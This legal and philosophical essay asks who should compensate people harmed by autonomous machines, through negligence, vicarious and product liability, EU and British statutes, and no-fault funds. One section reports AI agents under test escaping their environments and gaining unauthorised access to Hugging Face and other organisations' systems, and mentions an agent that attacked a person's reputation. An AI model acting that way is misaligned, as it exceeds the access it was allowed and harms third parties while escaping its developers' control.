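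Whether the operator had notice matters more. A company that knows about a charge beforehand can raise its prices, buy insurance or stay out of the business, but one that learns of it after the accident can do none of these. This counts against charging Ana's operator, because no rule required payment when it sent the robot out. But it knew the injury rate and could have put aside 20 euros per robot without being told to. A small firm that owned only the robot that hit her would have a much stronger complaint. To help Ana without being unfair to such a firm, a legislature would have to find most of the money elsewhere.

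## Developers, operators and insurers under liability law

So far, we have assumed in Ana's case that no law makes anyone pay without fault. Many legal systems do have such laws, and nearly all legal systems let an injured person sue someone who was careless. How much these laws help Ana depends on what she would have to prove and against whom.

### One doer and one sufferer

Huberman (2020), in *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, treats tort law as a practice of corrective justice. On this view, a lawsuit joins one particular doer to one particular sufferer of the same wrongful harm, and the doer has to repair the loss because it came from his own wrong. Autonomous machines seem to cut this link:

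1. A court can make a defendant repair a loss only if the defendant's wrongful act caused it.
2. In negligence, an act is wrongful if it creates an unreasonable risk that the defendant could have foreseen.
3. A machine that learns can cause harm that neither its maker nor its user could foresee, and something in its surroundings may explain the harm better than anything they did.
4. The machine is not a legal person, so it commits no wrong either.
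5. So the victim has nobody to sue, and the loss stays with her.

The third step is weaker in Ana's case than it looks. British courts generally ask whether the defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not how it would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, workmen left a manhole open with lamps around it, and a child was burned when one of the lamps fell in and caused an explosion. The explosion was unforeseeable, but burns were foreseeable, so the claim succeeded. In *Doughty v Turner*, a worker burned by an explosion of molten liquid lost his case because the court defined the foreseeable risk more narrowly, as burns from splashing. Ana's operator expects an injury like hers once a year, so foreseeability probably wouldn't defeat her claim. Her negligence claim fails because the risk was reasonable to run, and it would fail for the same reason if the machine had no autonomy.

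Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, borrows a solution from employment law. An employer has to pay for torts that its employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it chose and trained them. If a human courier had carelessly knocked Ana down, his employer would owe her 200,000 euros. By sending a robot that does exactly the same thing, the company escapes, which Huberman finds incongruous. He proposes that courts proceed as follows:

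1. The court looks at the machine's outward behaviour and asks whether it met the standard of a reasonable person in the same circumstances.
2. If it didn't, the court treats the machine as having committed a tort. Huberman calls such a machine a "pure legal agent", which can make other parties liable but is not itself a legal person.
3. Whoever deployed the machine is liable if the tort belongs to the characteristic risks of deploying it.

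The third step doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the particular accident. In *Ira S. Bushey v. United States* (1968), a drunk sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship in a drydock turned some wheels on the drydock wall for no apparent reason, and the ship fell against the dock. The government had to pay because its sailors regularly crossed the drydock drunk and damage to the dock was one of the risks of running the ship.

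Huberman's first step is almost the same as Himmelreich's comparison with a human courier, so under vicarious liability someone would owe Ana compensation in just those cases where Himmelreich finds a responsibility gap. In the blinding glare case, she gets no compensation because the robot has committed no tort.

It is also unclear whose duty the robot's tort breaches. An employee owes pedestrians a duty of care, and the employer is liable if the employee breaches it. The robot owes Ana no duty, just as Gray's dogs had no duty to wear collars. But Huberman's proposal doesn't need the machine to be a legal agent. One could say instead that the operator owes every pedestrian a duty to ensure that its machines behave as well as a reasonable person would. Ana would then have an ordinary claim-right against the operator, and the operator would breach its duty whenever a robot fell short of that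 standard, even if the operator could not have prevented the failure.

Huberman objects to simply dropping the requirement of wrongdoing. Without it, he argues, it is unfair to make one defendant bear a loss that everyone who benefits from the activity could share. If each firm paid 20 euros per robot into a pool, that would largely meet his objection.

The main rules compare as follows.

| Rule | What Ana must prove | Who then owes her compensation |
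|---|---|---|
| Negligence | someone failed to take reasonable care, and this caused her injury | whoever was careless |
| Vicarious liability, on Huberman's proposal | the robot behaved worse than a reasonable person would have, in the course of its deployment | whoever deployed it, here the operator |
| Product liability | the robot was defective, and the defect caused her injury | the manufacturer and certain other firms in the supply chain |
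| Strict liability for running robots | a robot injured her | whoever the law names, most likely the operator |

Common-law courts apply the last rule mainly to exceptionally dangerous activities, such as using explosives or keeping wild animals. Huberman thinks autonomous machines don't belong in this group, since many of them should be safer than the people they replace. A legislature could include them anyway, for the reasons that favour holding a faultless operator liable.

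### The European product liability directive

The operator best fit the principles for choosing a payer, but the European Union has mostly chosen the developer. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for the damage their defective products cause, even if they were not careless. It replaces a 1985 directive that did not mention software. The new directive counts software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet, and treats an AI developer as a manufacturer.

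The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to apply to older robots. The directive originally said "after 9 December", so neither directive would have covered a robot sold on the 9th. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

Member states must write the rules into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If Ana's country misses the deadline, she cannot sue the developer under the directive itself, because directives impose duties on states, not on companies. She could ask a court to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible. If that failed, she might sue the state for its delay, as Andrea Francovich did.

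Ana's main defendant would be the robot's manufacturer, together with the maker of any defective component, such as the navigation software. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative or, if there is neither, the firm that stores and ships its products. If she cannot identify any of these in the EU, she can ask a distributor to name one of them or its own supplier, and the distributor becomes liable if it does not do so within a month. When several firms are liable, she can claim the full amount from any of them, and no contract can limit what they owe her.

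An operator counts as a manufacturer, and can be liable as one, if it developed the robots for its own use or presents itself as their maker by putting its name on them. A delivery company that paints its logo on someone else's robots might therefore count as their manufacturer. An operator can also become liable by substantially modifying robots, but not merely by running them.

**What counts as a defect.** Ana has to show that the robot lacked the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour, like Matthias's robot dog, should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. But a preamble only guides interpretation, and the binding article merely lists the ability to learn among the circumstances a court must consider.

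The outcome depends largely on whether the court assesses the safety of the whole fleet or only the turn that led to the accident. If 10,000 robots make 4,000 deliveries each and injure one person, that is one injury in 40 million deliveries, and the public may not be entitled to expect better. A court that looked only at the moment of the accident could find that pedestrians are entitled to expect a robot not to drive into them. The directive doesn't specify which approach applies. The second would make the developer pay for nearly every collision its robots cause, which would leave the requirement of a defect with little effect. A developer with good accident figures therefore probably has a reasonable chance of winning.

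**Evidence.** Once Ana has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, if necessary in a form that is easy to understand. The court must presume a defect if the developer withholds this evidence, if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such injuries, or if an obvious malfunction caused the accident. According to the preamble, a robot that lacks legally required logging equipment counts as breaking such a safety rule.

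If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court will presume a defect once Ana shows that one was likely, and she doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The same rule applies to proving that the defect caused her injury. The developer can rebut all of these presumptions, and they help only when a defect exists but is hard to prove. The disclosure rules may be more useful to someone who mainly wants an explanation. However, she has to start a lawsuit to use them, and the court will limit disclosure to what the case requires.

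A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It cannot use this defence when software within its control caused the defect, and a manufacturer that can still send updates retains control. So if Sony was still updating a robot dog, it could not escape liability by arguing that the dog learned to gallop in the customer's apartment.

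The developer can also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the developer itself knew. Ana's developer could hardly argue that nobody knew its robots sometimes hit people, but it might argue that nobody could have found the particular flaw behind this turn. Courts will have to decide how narrowly to describe the defect, much as they did with the burns in *Hughes* and *Doughty*. Member states may abolish this defence for specific types of product if the public interest justifies it, so the outcome of Ana's claim could depend on the country.

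The directive covers Ana's medical bills and lost earnings because they result from a physical injury. It also covers medically recognised psychological harm and, with exceptions for professional use, damage to property or data. It leaves compensation for pain and suffering to national law. Purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not grounds for a claim under the directive, and only human beings can claim.

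She must sue within three years of when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable firm. In any case, her claim expires ten years after the robot went on the market, or twenty-five if her injury was slow to emerge. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, and according to the preamble, an AI system can make such a modification to itself by continuing to learn.

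### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The product liability directive leaves national rules on fault in place. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second measure, the AI Liability Directive, to make those rules easier to use in claims over harm caused by AI. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. Both companies and individuals could have relied on the directive, for any type of loss that national law recognised. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally did so later that year.

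Ana loses little by this, because the presumption linked a fault to a harm and her case involves no fault. She would have gained more from the law the European Parliament asked for in October 2020, which would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, for up to two million euros in cases of death or injury, and required them to carry insurance. The Commission's later proposal provided only for a future review of whether such a rule was needed.

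Without a common rule, the result depends on the country where the robot hit Ana. French law makes the custodian of a thing liable for the damage it does, without proof of fault. The operator would normally be the robot's custodian, but French courts define custody as use, direction and control, so an operator might argue that it does not direct a machine that steers itself. In Germany, Ana would generally have to prove fault, unless the robot came under the rules that make keepers of motor vehicles strictly liable. Member states can still make operators strictly liable, because the product liability directive restricts only liability based on a defect.

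### Paying the victim first in Britain

Under Great Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer is liable to anyone who suffers damage as a result. The victim has to prove that the vehicle at least partly caused the accident, but doesn't have to show that anybody was careless or that anything was wrong with the software.

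After paying the victim, the insurer can recover the money from anyone else who is liable, such as the manufacturer. The developer and the operator may argue for years about which of them should bear the loss, but the victim doesn't have to wait for the outcome. An insurer may refuse to compensate a policyholder who made prohibited changes to the software or knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update. It must still pay a pedestrian whom the vehicle hit, but can then seek the money from the policyholder. As in other accident claims, the victim receives less if her own carelessness contributed to the accident.

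The insurer owes the money because it chose to sell a contract that carries a statutory duty to pay, even though it neither built the vehicle nor sent it out. The statute therefore creates a remedial right against a party that wronged nobody.

Hardly anyone has had reason to use the Act, because it applies only to vehicles that the government has recognised as able to drive themselves safely. The government had listed none by the time Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which replaces the original list with a system of authorisation. In 2025 the government said it expected the new system to be fully in force in the second half of 2027. There appears to be no reported judgment on the insurer's liability. Ana's robot would be covered only if the law treated it as a motor vehicle and the government approved it, which is doubtful for a machine that travels on the pavement.

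### What the rules leave uncovered

The table shows which gaps remain under each rule.

| Rule | No defect and no carelessness | Purely financial loss | Untraceable operator | Insolvent firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | gap | usually a gap | gap | gap, unless insured |
| Vicarious liability | gap if a careful person would have done the same | usually a gap | gap | gap, unless insured |
| EU directive | gap | gap | covered if a liable maker, importer or seller can be found | gap, unless another liable firm can pay |
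| Strict liability for operators | covered | depends on the statute | gap | gap, unless insured |
| British 2018 Act | covered, for approved vehicles | gap | covered if the vehicle's insurer can be found | covered, unless the insurer fails |

Suppose that after Ana's accident the police close the street for an afternoon and a café loses 3,000 euros in sales. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, because it does not result from an injury to the café owner or damage to her property. English and American courts usually refuse to award damages for it in negligence, partly because a single accident could otherwise lead to an unlimited number of claims. Few people will be troubled that a café must bear the loss of one afternoon's sales. But most of the harm done by software agents that trade, make bookings or advise on contracts will probably be financial. If so, this gap will matter more for them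 than for robots.

The directive's chain of importers and distributors works well for a physical robot that somebody sold, but it does little when an anonymous person runs an agent at home. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, so there may be no manufacturer to sue. A claim by Shambaugh would fail earlier, because the directive does not cover damage to reputation.

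Strict liability does not help a victim when the liable party is insolvent, which is why the British rule puts the duty to compensate on an insurer. For other cases, the directive allows but does not require member states to set up compensation schemes.

### American law in 2026

Tort law in the United States is mostly state law. A section of California's Civil Code that took effect on 1 January 2026 applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. They may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), which quotes the section.

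This rejects Matthias's argument that a machine's independence frees its maker from liability. But it removes an excuse without creating a duty, so Ana would still have to prove negligence or a defect. Her operator never needed the excuse, because it can defend itself by showing that it took care.

She might do better with a product claim. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (California Supreme Court, 1978), once an injured person shows that a product's design caused her injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The developer of a robot that injures one person in 40 million deliveries might well be able to prove that.

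A delivery robot is plainly a product, but it is less clear whether a chatbot is one. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) examines why the distinction between products and services matters. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother alleged that a chatbot had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A federal court in Florida let much of her product liability case proceed, but only where it concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The ruling was preliminary, and the court did not decide whether the app was defective.

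Claimants have since pleaded more than one theory of liability in case one fails. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, alleges a defective design and a failure to warn, each under both strict product liability and negligence. A California court has agreed to coordinate a group of suits against OpenAI under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Coordination lets the courts manage similar suits together, but does not settle whether OpenAI is liable in any of them.

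### AI agents outside their test environments

In July 2026 two AI companies disclosed that agents they were testing had got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A week later it added that the models had also used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI worked with Hugging Face on the investigation and promised stronger safeguards, but its statement did not mention compensation.

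The Record reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. That may settle part of the question of blame, but OpenAI could still have been careless, so whether it owes Hugging Face anything remains open.

The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic attributed the incidents to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). GovTech reported that Anthropic did not name the organisations, and that neither they nor Anthropic had noticed the incidents at the time.

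Shambaugh knew that he had suffered harm but couldn't find the operator. In Anthropic's case, the operator knew who was responsible for the agents, but the three organisations affected might never have learned that they had anyone to complain to if Anthropic had not gone through its records. Neither company's case is clearly a responsibility gap. A connection left open through a misunderstanding looks like ordinary carelessness, although a court might have to decide how to divide responsibility for it between Anthropic and its partner.

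The first lawsuits over the Hugging Face incident came from parties other than Hugging Face. On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Bot Mutiny reports that the suit alleges a breach of California's computer crime law and relies on the new section of the Civil Code to block the argument that the agents acted on their own. "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents," the nonprofit argued (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It wants a court order to prevent another incident (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

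The new section concerns harm "to the plaintiff". The agents broke into Hugging Face, not the nonprofit, so the court may have to decide whether the nonprofit itself was harmed. Either way, an order against further break-ins would protect future victims but would not compensate Hugging Face.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance by knowingly testing a dangerous product without proper oversight (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*). He wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and to impose financial penalties. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the state had singled the company out for problems that other AI developers also face. Because a public nuisance is a wrong to the public at large, the state can sue whether or not Hugging Face complains, and a victory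 for the state would not by itself give Hugging Face a right to compensation.

In Europe, the argument is about whether the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers models that escape during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Citing Euronews, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), formal proceedings could begin in December 2026 or January 2027 and lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

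The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this exempts both incidents, since they happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act partly supports this view, because it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. It also denies the exemption to testing in real-world conditions, but the companies can answer that they never meant to test anything in the real world. The case for the exemption is strongest where the model was an internal prototype, as one of OpenAI's was, and weaker where the model was already on the market.

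A fine would go into public funds in any case. Hugging Face and the three organisations would have to rely on national law to recover their losses in Europe, because the product liability directive compensates only human beings. Even a private person would face an obstacle under the directive if an escaped test model deleted their family photographs, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it had not put the product on the market or into service.

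## Compensation funds and the state

Ana can get compensation under ordinary liability law only if someone's carelessness or defective product caused her injury, and in her case there may be neither. A legislature can instead set up a fund that must compensate anyone injured by a delivery robot.

Under such a law, the robot companies owe contributions to the fund whether or not their robots hurt anyone, and the fund owes Ana 200,000 euros once she meets the conditions in the statute. Because the fund owes this to her in particular, she has an ordinary claim-right against it, even though nobody was at fault. The companies owe her nothing directly, much as individual taxpayers don't owe a pensioner her pension.

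People who meet a compensation fund's conditions have a claim if the statute says the fund *must* pay them. If it says only that the fund *may* pay, they depend on its managers' goodwill. Ana also needs somewhere to appeal if the fund wrongly turns her down.

### New Zealand's accident scheme

New Zealand has had a fund of this kind since 1974, following a royal commission chaired by the judge Owen Woodhouse. The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), a state body, covers residents and visitors for accidental injuries at home, at work, on the road or anywhere else. A claimant has to show that an accident caused her injury, but not that anyone was at fault or even that anyone else was involved.

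Employers, earners and vehicle owners pay levies, and the government contributes from taxes. The levy on earners rose to 1.75 per cent in April 2026, according to Insurance Business' *ACC's rehabilitation gains mask a growing levy risk* (2026). ACC pays for treatment and rehabilitation and replaces 80 per cent of lost earnings. Libatique (2026), in *ACC weekly compensation ceiling rises under new index review*, puts the maximum payment for lost earnings at NZ$2,466.20 a week from July 2026. People with a lasting impairment can also get a lump sum, but ACC generally pays nothing for pain and suffering as such.

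ACC's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) reports more than 2.1 million new claims in the year to June 2025, in a country of just over five million people. Most were for minor injuries. Claims cost NZ$8.1 billion that year. More than NZ$5 billion of that went on treatment and rehabilitation, and about NZ$3 billion on compensation.

In exchange, injured people "forgo the right to sue for compensatory damages", in the words of ACC's *Service Agreement 2026/27* (2026), although Parliament made that choice for them. They can still sue for exemplary damages, which punish outrageous conduct.

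Suppose that 80,000 euros of Ana's loss is treatment costs and 120,000 is lost earnings. Under New Zealand's terms, ignoring the weekly maximum, she would receive the full cost of treatment and 96,000 euros for earnings, a total of 176,000. Without the scheme she might get nothing. But if a robot hit a pedestrian because its operator had neglected the brakes, and the pedestrian had the same losses, he would also receive 176,000 euros and could not sue for the rest. The scheme therefore helps Ana partly at the expense of people who had good cases against someone. In return, those people avoid the delay of a lawsuit and the risk that the defendant has no money.

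The scheme also treats Ana differently from her neighbour with the virus. ACC does not cover most illnesses, so the neighbour would rely on public health care and ordinary welfare benefits, which are usually less generous than 80 per cent of earnings. If it doesn't matter who caused an injury, it is hard to see why the community should treat injured people so much better than sick people. The difference would be easier to justify in a fund limited to robots and paid for by robot companies, because those companies create the risk of collisions and had nothing to do with the virus.

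New Zealand's system could accommodate such a fund. ACC has five separate accounts, and none may subsidise another, so levies on road users largely pay for road injuries. *Two million injury claims hit ACC in a single year* (Libatique, 2026) reports that road injuries made up less than 2 per cent of claims in 2025 but cost nearly ten times as much per claim as sports injuries. A sixth account could collect a levy from robot operators.

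A claimant who disagrees with an ACC decision can ask for a review and then appeal to a court. In ACC's *March 2026 Quarterly Performance Report* (2026), 93 per cent of reviews were decided in ACC's favour at a hearing or ended before one. The figure includes cases that the two sides settled, so it doesn't show how often ACC's original decisions were right.

### The American vaccine programme

The United States has a much narrower fund, for vaccine injuries. In 1986 Congress, worried that lawsuits would cause vaccine shortages, created a programme that compensates injured people and limits manufacturers' liability. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) describes how it works. A tax of 75 cents on each dose of a covered vaccine goes into a trust fund. People who believe that a vaccine injured them file a petition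 against the health secretary. A special master, a court officer who acts much like a judge, decides the petition.

She has to prove that the vaccine caused her injury, but not that anyone was at fault. An official table lists injuries associated with each vaccine and how soon they must appear. If hers matches an entry, the law presumes causation unless the government proves another cause. If it doesn't, she needs a medical theory connecting the vaccine with the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and plausible timing. Ana could easily prove causation, since the robot hit her in the street. It would be much harder for a patient who thinks an AI system's poor advice made her illness worse, and a similar table might help her.

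Awards cover medical care, lost earnings, and pain and suffering, and the award for a death is $250,000. The programme also pays petitioners' lawyers, sometimes when the petition fails.

By 1 August 2026, the programme had compensated 13,310 petitions and dismissed 13,360, and had paid out about $5.6 billion since 1988, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the federal agency that administers it. These totals understate a petitioner's chances, because more than 4,300 of the dismissals came in 2011 and 2012, while the court was clearing a large group of claims that vaccines cause autism. Of the petitions filed between 2006 and 2024 that have been decided, 74 per cent succeeded. A decision takes two to three years on average.

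Petitioners must use the programme before suing a manufacturer for more than $1,000, but they don't give up their right to sue by entering it. After the judgment, they can accept the award and give up that right, or reject it and go to court, where the law still bars some claims. They can also withdraw and sue if the special master takes longer than 240 days.

Some lawyers have filed petitions intending to use this exit. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) describes one who had filed and withdrawn about 320 petitions so that his clients could sue over Gardasil, a vaccine against the virus that causes most cervical cancer. The option lets petitioners leave a slow fund, but it weakens the protection Congress promised manufacturers.

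People who attribute an injury to a COVID-19 vaccine have to use a different programme. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) lists 14,760 claims by 1 June 2026. Officials had decided 8,004 of them, found 149 eligible and paid 90. Many claimants never sent the required medical records and others may have had weak cases, so these figures don't prove that the officials were too strict. But the officials work for the department that runs the programme, and claimants cannot appeal to a court. A fund can therefore have a budget and a legal duty to pay even if claimants cannot have an independent judge review its decisions.

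### Britain's fund for untraced and uninsured drivers

British motor insurers run a fund, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, for people whose duty-bearer has disappeared or cannot pay. The Bureau is a not-for-profit company founded in 1946, and its objectives include compensating "victims of uninsured and untraced drivers fairly and promptly" (MIB, 2025). Insurers that sell compulsory motor cover must belong to the Bureau and pay its levy, which they pass on to drivers in their premiums.

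The Bureau pays only if the victim shows that the driver would have been liable in court, which usually means proving carelessness, so this is not a no-fault scheme. The Bureau itself did nothing wrong, but it pays roughly what the driver should have paid. It applies stricter limits to property damage when nobody can identify the vehicle. In a 2024 campaign, the Bureau said that an uninsured or hit-and-run driver hits someone in the UK every 20 minutes, or about 26,000 victims a year.

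A victim keeps the right to sue the driver. If she wins a judgment against an uninsured driver, she normally transfers it to the Bureau in return for payment, so that the Bureau can try to recover the money.

For a long time it was unclear whether victims had any right to be paid. The Bureau's obligations come from agreements with the transport minister, and English law traditionally allowed only the parties to a contract to enforce it, so the Bureau strictly owed its duty to the minister rather than to victims. Judges noticed this difficulty, but the Bureau customarily did not raise it, and victims were paid anyway. A 1999 statute now lets people enforce many contracts made for their benefit.

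The three schemes solve different versions of the missing-defendant problem.

| Scheme | No one owes a duty to compensate | The wrongdoer cannot be found | The wrongdoer cannot pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | pays | pays | pays |
| US vaccine programme | pays, if a covered vaccine caused the injury | pays, on the same condition | pays, on the same condition |
| Motor Insurers' Bureau | does not pay | pays | pays, if the driver was uninsured |

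Ana needs the first column. Shambaugh, whose agent's operator stayed anonymous, would need the second, provided that the scheme covered harm to reputation.

### Proposals for autonomous systems

In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019), the American tort scholars Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin propose something close to the New Zealand model, limited to highly automated vehicles. Manufacturers would finance a fund for injuries arising from the vehicles' operation. Victims would not have to prove a defect, but they would lose their right to sue the manufacturer over those injuries.

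*The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (2021), by Olivia Erdélyi and Gábor Erdélyi, starts from the problem of unforeseeable harm. It proposes a guarantee scheme modelled on those in financial regulation. The scheme would compensate people whose claims are impossible, or extremely hard, to win in court, and AI companies would pay at least part of the cost.

*Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by an expert group advising the European Commission, is more cautious. It recommends funds mainly for people who are already entitled to compensation but cannot collect it, for example because nobody can identify the technology that harmed them or because its operator has no insurance. Such a fund would work like the Motor Insurers' Bureau and would not help Ana. In its business plan, the Bureau says it will examine its own role in relation to autonomous vehicles (MIB, 2025).

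The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics is the most useful proposal to apply to Ana's case because it concerns robots in general. It asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance, backed by a fund for damage that no policy covers. Each robot would have a registration number linking it to its fund. The Parliament left open whether liability should be strict. The following steps assume that it is, and that the scheme was in place before the accident.

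1. Ana, or a witness, reads the number on the robot. The register shows which fund covers it.
2. She proves that she lost 200,000 euros and that the robot's harmful functioning caused the loss. She doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless.
3. Since no insurance policy covers the accident, the fund owes her the money.
4. The operator has contributed to the fund and may therefore benefit from a limit on its own liability.
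5. Ana still wants to know why the robot turned. The resolution also recommended that advanced robots carry a "black box" recording their actions and the logic behind them, so the information should exist, but she would need a separate right to see it.

The Parliament suggested either a single payment when a robot goes on sale or regular payments while it is in use. For a robot that lasts five years, an expected cost of 20 euros a year could be charged as 100 euros at purchase. The charge would also have to cover the cost of running the fund. ACC spends 90.7 per cent of its expenditure on clients, and if the robot fund spent the same share, the yearly charge would be about 22 euros.

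A fund for software agents would be harder to finance than one for pavement robots, because agents are harder to count. One person can start a thousand copies of a program and delete them within the hour. The agent that attacked Shambaugh also used models from several providers. A charge on developers' revenue would be simpler to collect than a charge per agent, but careful users would then pay for reckless ones. The Commission's 2022 liability proposals did not include a fund.

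### Whether funds make people less careful

If a fund pays for every accident, companies may have less reason to prevent them. How much less depends on how the fund charges its members. If the 100 small firms in the earlier pooling example pay equal contributions, a firm that halves its injury rate saves the fund an average of 1,000 euros a year but lowers its own bill by only 10 euros. The other 99 firms receive the rest of the benefit. If contributions reflect each firm's own record, the firm keeps nearly all of the saving. But when a small firm's robots injure one person a century, its record takes decades to become informative, so the fund would also have to consider near misses or the quality of the firm's safety tests.

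Most of the evidence on deterrence comes from American states that adopted no-fault motor insurance, under which a driver's own insurer pays for minor injuries and victims can sue only in more serious cases. Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001), in *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, found that these laws were associated with more fatal accidents. David Loughran's study for the RAND Corporation, also from 2001, found no significant effect on accident rates or careless driving. The disagreement is partly about method, since states that adopt no-fault laws may differ from other states in ways that also affect road safety.

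Neither result transfers easily to robots. Drivers have a strong reason to avoid crashes whatever the law says, because they may die in them. A company's managers are rarely in danger from the robots they send out, so the threat of having to pay may matter more to them. But a company that loses its licence after a series of accidents loses its whole business, a much larger penalty than a higher contribution.

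A fund can also work to prevent injuries. Woodhouse put prevention first, rehabilitation second and "the duty to compensate" third, in a passage that the Actuaries Institute reproduces. ACC spent NZ$68 million on preventing injuries in 2024/25 and estimated that each dollar saved NZ$1.92. This estimate doesn't show whether the country would have fewer accidents if people could sue, but a body that has to pay for every injury has a good financial reason to find out what causes them. Where someone was careless, the fund can pay the victim first and then recover the money from that person, as the Motor Insurers' Bureau does with uninsured drivers.

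### Money without an explanation

The other common complaint is that a fund buys the victim's silence. The fund that Congress set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001 provides some evidence for this, since it required people to give up most lawsuits in exchange for payment. Gillian Hadfield's *Framing the Choice between Cash and the Courthouse* (2008) reports a survey of people who faced this choice. Many thought that giving up a lawsuit meant giving up more than money. They had wanted to learn what happened, to have someone publicly held to account, and to help prevent a repetition.

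The vaccine programme has a similar limitation. The health secretary answers the petition, so the manufacturer doesn't have to explain itself. About 60 per cent of awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury, so a petitioner can receive a substantial sum and still not know whether it did.

New Zealand separates the two questions. A patient injured during treatment can claim from ACC and also complain to the Health and Disability Commissioner, who can investigate what happened. *Accountability sought by patients following adverse events from medical care* (2006), by Marie Bismark and colleagues, found that many injured patients who complained wanted an explanation or changes that would protect other patients, and few wanted to punish anyone. So people can still want an explanation after they are paid, but they need somewhere to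 ask for one. In Ana's case, the law could give a safety investigator access to the robot's logs and require the investigator to report to her, whether or not she had accepted the fund's money.

### States as primary agents of justice

Each of these funds depends on a state. New Zealand's Parliament compels people to pay levies, Congress taxes vaccine doses, and British law requires insurers to belong to the Bureau. If the state can create a duty-bearer whenever one is missing, it seems natural to make the state the duty-bearer of last resort.

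Onora O'Neill's *Agents of Justice* (2001) explains the appeal and main weakness of this idea. A *primary* agent of justice can decide how principles of justice take effect within some area, and can create other bodies and assign them powers and tasks. *Secondary* agents contribute to justice mainly by meeting the requirements that primary agents impose on them. In Ana's case, the state that licenses the robots is a primary agent, and the operator that obeys the licence conditions and pays the levy is a secondary one.

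O'Neill objects to assuming that states will always do this job. Some are unjust, and others are too weak to meet their obligations even if they want to. Declarations of universal rights tend to assign the matching duties to states anyway, so the people who most need protection have claims against the bodies least able to provide it. She argues that the line between primary and secondary agents is less clear in such places. A large international company may be able to do more for justice than the government does, and obeying the few laws that exist does not excuse it from doing so.

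A government may run hospitals well and still have no engineers who can examine a robot's navigation software. If a foreign company operates ten thousand robots there, O'Neill's view suggests that the company should set up a compensation scheme and publish its accident figures without waiting for a law. The company then has a reason to act, but not a duty that Ana can enforce. Victims in weak states remain in much the same position as before, because several parties ought to act but no court can make them.

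Even capable states can struggle to fund the compensation they promise. In June 2025 ACC estimated that existing claims would eventually cost NZ$63.6 billion, while its investments were worth NZ$51.1 billion. The government has raised levies and told ACC to control its costs. A legislature can also change who qualifies, and sometimes a minister can do so alone. The US health secretary added certain shoulder injuries to the vaccine table in 2017. A January 2021 rule removed them, but another secretary withdrew that rule. In Hohfeld's terms, a future victim has a claim under the current rules but no immunity against changes to them.

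### What human rights law requires of states

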